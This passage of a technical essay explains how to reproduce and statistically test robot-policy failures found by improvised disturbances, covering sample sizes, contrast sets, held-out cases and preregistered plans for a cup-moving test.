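The second laboratory doesn't know p, the probability that the failure recurs when the disturbance is repeated, and the first laboratory's estimate is probably too high. If a tester improvises 50 different disturbances, once each, against a policy that fails 10 percent of the time with or without a disturbance, the tester will see about five failures and may report all five as weaknesses. Each will recur in only 10 percent of repeats, because the disturbances didn't cause them.

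Seeing the failure again shows that it is possible, but not that the disturbance caused it. If the policy fails in 10 percent of undisturbed runs, nine repeats of a disturbance that has no effect will still include at least one failure 61 percent of the time. To show that a disturbance such as moving the cup makes failure more likely, the laboratory has to compare disturbed with undisturbed runs. If the true failure rates are 30 and 10 percent, it needs about 62 runs of each kind, or 124 in total, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

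### When the failure does not come back

If a second laboratory repeats the test without seeing the failure, its results limit how common the failure can be there. Nine successes in a row rule out a failure rate above 28 percent with 95 percent confidence, and thirty rule out a rate above about 10 percent. These successes do not refute the original failure, which the first laboratory has on video.

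Whether the clean repeats contradict the first laboratory's result depends on how often that laboratory saw the failure. If it saw 3 failures in 10 runs, the true rate could be between about 7 and 65 percent, so nine clean repeats elsewhere are compatible with its result. If it saw 8 in 10, the true rate is probably at least 44 percent, and nine clean repeats would then happen less than 1 percent of the time. In that case, the two tests probably differed in some way.

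If the second laboratory does not see the failure, the record of the original test can help it find what differed. The cup may have moved 7 cm instead of 9, or half a second earlier. The second laboratory may have used another version of the policy, or its robot may take in images more often. Even when everything matches, the outcome can vary, as when the humanoid Digit recovered from one impact and fell after another that was almost identical.

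If the records show no difference, the most informative next step is to repeat the disturbance on the first robot, because tests on the second robot alone can't separate the possible explanations. If the first robot still fails, something about that robot or its room matters, such as the friction of the gripper pads or the height of the camera. If it no longer fails, conditions in the first laboratory have changed or the original result was partly due to chance.

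### Turning an improvised find into a scripted test

The claim that the policy fails "when a cup moves late" covers many events, and the cup story describes only one of them. To test the claim, a laboratory has to script that event and then vary it.

The first step is to describe the event in numbers from the record, for example that the gripper was 4 cm from the cup when the tester slid the cup 9 cm away from the robot in half a second. The description should also include the tester's reason for acting. If the tester moved the cup because the arm hesitated, a script that moves the cup when the gripper comes within a set distance may miss the weakness. The script could instead move the cup when the gripper slows below a set speed near it.

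The laboratory should then check that the task remained possible. Pakdamansavoji looked at images from just before and after the change in 400 of the benchmark's changed scenes, without knowing how the policy had done. A competent robot could still have carried out the instruction in 398 of them, and the other two were unclear. A disturbance can also complete a task by itself, because CALVIN's software may count a block that someone has moved 6 cm as one that the robot has pushed. To catch this, Pakdamansavoji requires that the software's result not change while the robot holds still after the move.

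The next step is to create a family of similar events by varying the original event's distance, direction and phase. The starting scenes need to vary as well, and *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024) gives a method for this. A contrast set is made by drawing test cases at random and making small, deliberate changes to each. Anwar and colleagues distinguish changes to the instruction from changes to the scene, and record whether each change alters what the robot should do. Moving the cup does, because the gripper has to go somewhere else, but dimming the lights does not, so the scorer can apply the original criterion unchanged.

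In simulation, Anwar and colleagues tested a policy that pushes blocks around a table, using 250 randomly drawn cases. Moving the block that the robot had to push did little harm, but reversing the direction in the instruction did much more. The policy sometimes still pushed a block to the right when the instruction had been changed to "left". They made every change before the run began, but the same design works for changes during a run.

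Anwar and colleagues point out that researchers often perturb only a few hand-picked cases, which demonstrates a policy but doesn't evaluate it. They also tried a shortcut that resembles many improvised sessions, in which the experimenter gives one instruction after another and resets the scene only when the next instruction becomes impossible. This saved a lot of work but gave poor estimates of the policy's performance. For the cup, the family should therefore use starting positions drawn at random, and at most one should be the scene where the tester first saw the failure.

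Suppose the laboratory tries six combinations, with ten runs each, and gets these failures:

| | Cup moves 4 cm | Cup moves 8 cm | Cup moves 12 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the reach | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Just before the grasp | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Late moves of 8 cm or more look harmful. The table is useful for forming this hypothesis but is a poor test of it, because the laboratory noticed the pattern in the same runs that it would use as evidence. Even if all six combinations had a true failure rate of 30 percent, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one of them failed five or more times out of ten.

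CALVIN-MAX keeps exploratory cases separate from held-out ones. Pakdamansavoji formed six hypotheses on the exploratory cases and fixed them before running the held-out ones. The main hypothesis was that arriving late makes a perceptual change less harmful relative to a physical one. The gap was 9.3 points on the exploratory cases and 6.0 on the held-out ones, and it shrank for nine of the ten policies. Some held-out cases reused instruction chains from the exploratory set, and on the cases that did not, the gap was 4.8 points. An effect that also appears on held-out cases is more believable, and its smaller size there is a better guide for anyone planning to repeat the test.

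Pakdamansavoji wrote down what to conclude if a hypothesis failed or held only for some policies. Two of the six hypotheses needed runs that the new cases didn't include, so it labelled those results exploratory. The plan was a dated internal document, which outsiders can't check. A laboratory could register its plan publicly or publish a hash of the file before the first run.

For the cup, the plan might be to draw a new starting scene and slide direction for each pair of runs, slide the cup 8 to 12 cm early in one run and just before the grasp in the other, and choose the order at random. If the true success rates are 80 percent for early slides and 50 percent for late ones, about 42 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At two minutes per run, the 42 pairs would take just under three hours. The 60 exploratory runs don't count towards the total.

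If the script produces no failures but the original tester can still make the policy fail, the family of scripted perturbations probably leaves out something the tester reacts to. Recording the tester and a colleague as they take turns improvising again could show what it is. The laboratory would then add that cue to the script and repeat the process with fresh runs.

Developers may want to train on the family. *F4R* (2026), for example, uses failures during deployment to decide which scenes to rebuild in simulation and how to vary them for further training. A policy trained on the family needs new draws for its next test. It also needs ordinary undisturbed runs, because the benefit may not carry over to them. When Liu and colleagues added human recovery demonstrations to the training of GR00T N1.5, its success rate from recorded failures rose from 17.8 to 21.2 percent, while its success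 rate on ordinary tasks rose only from 86.5 to 87.2 percent.
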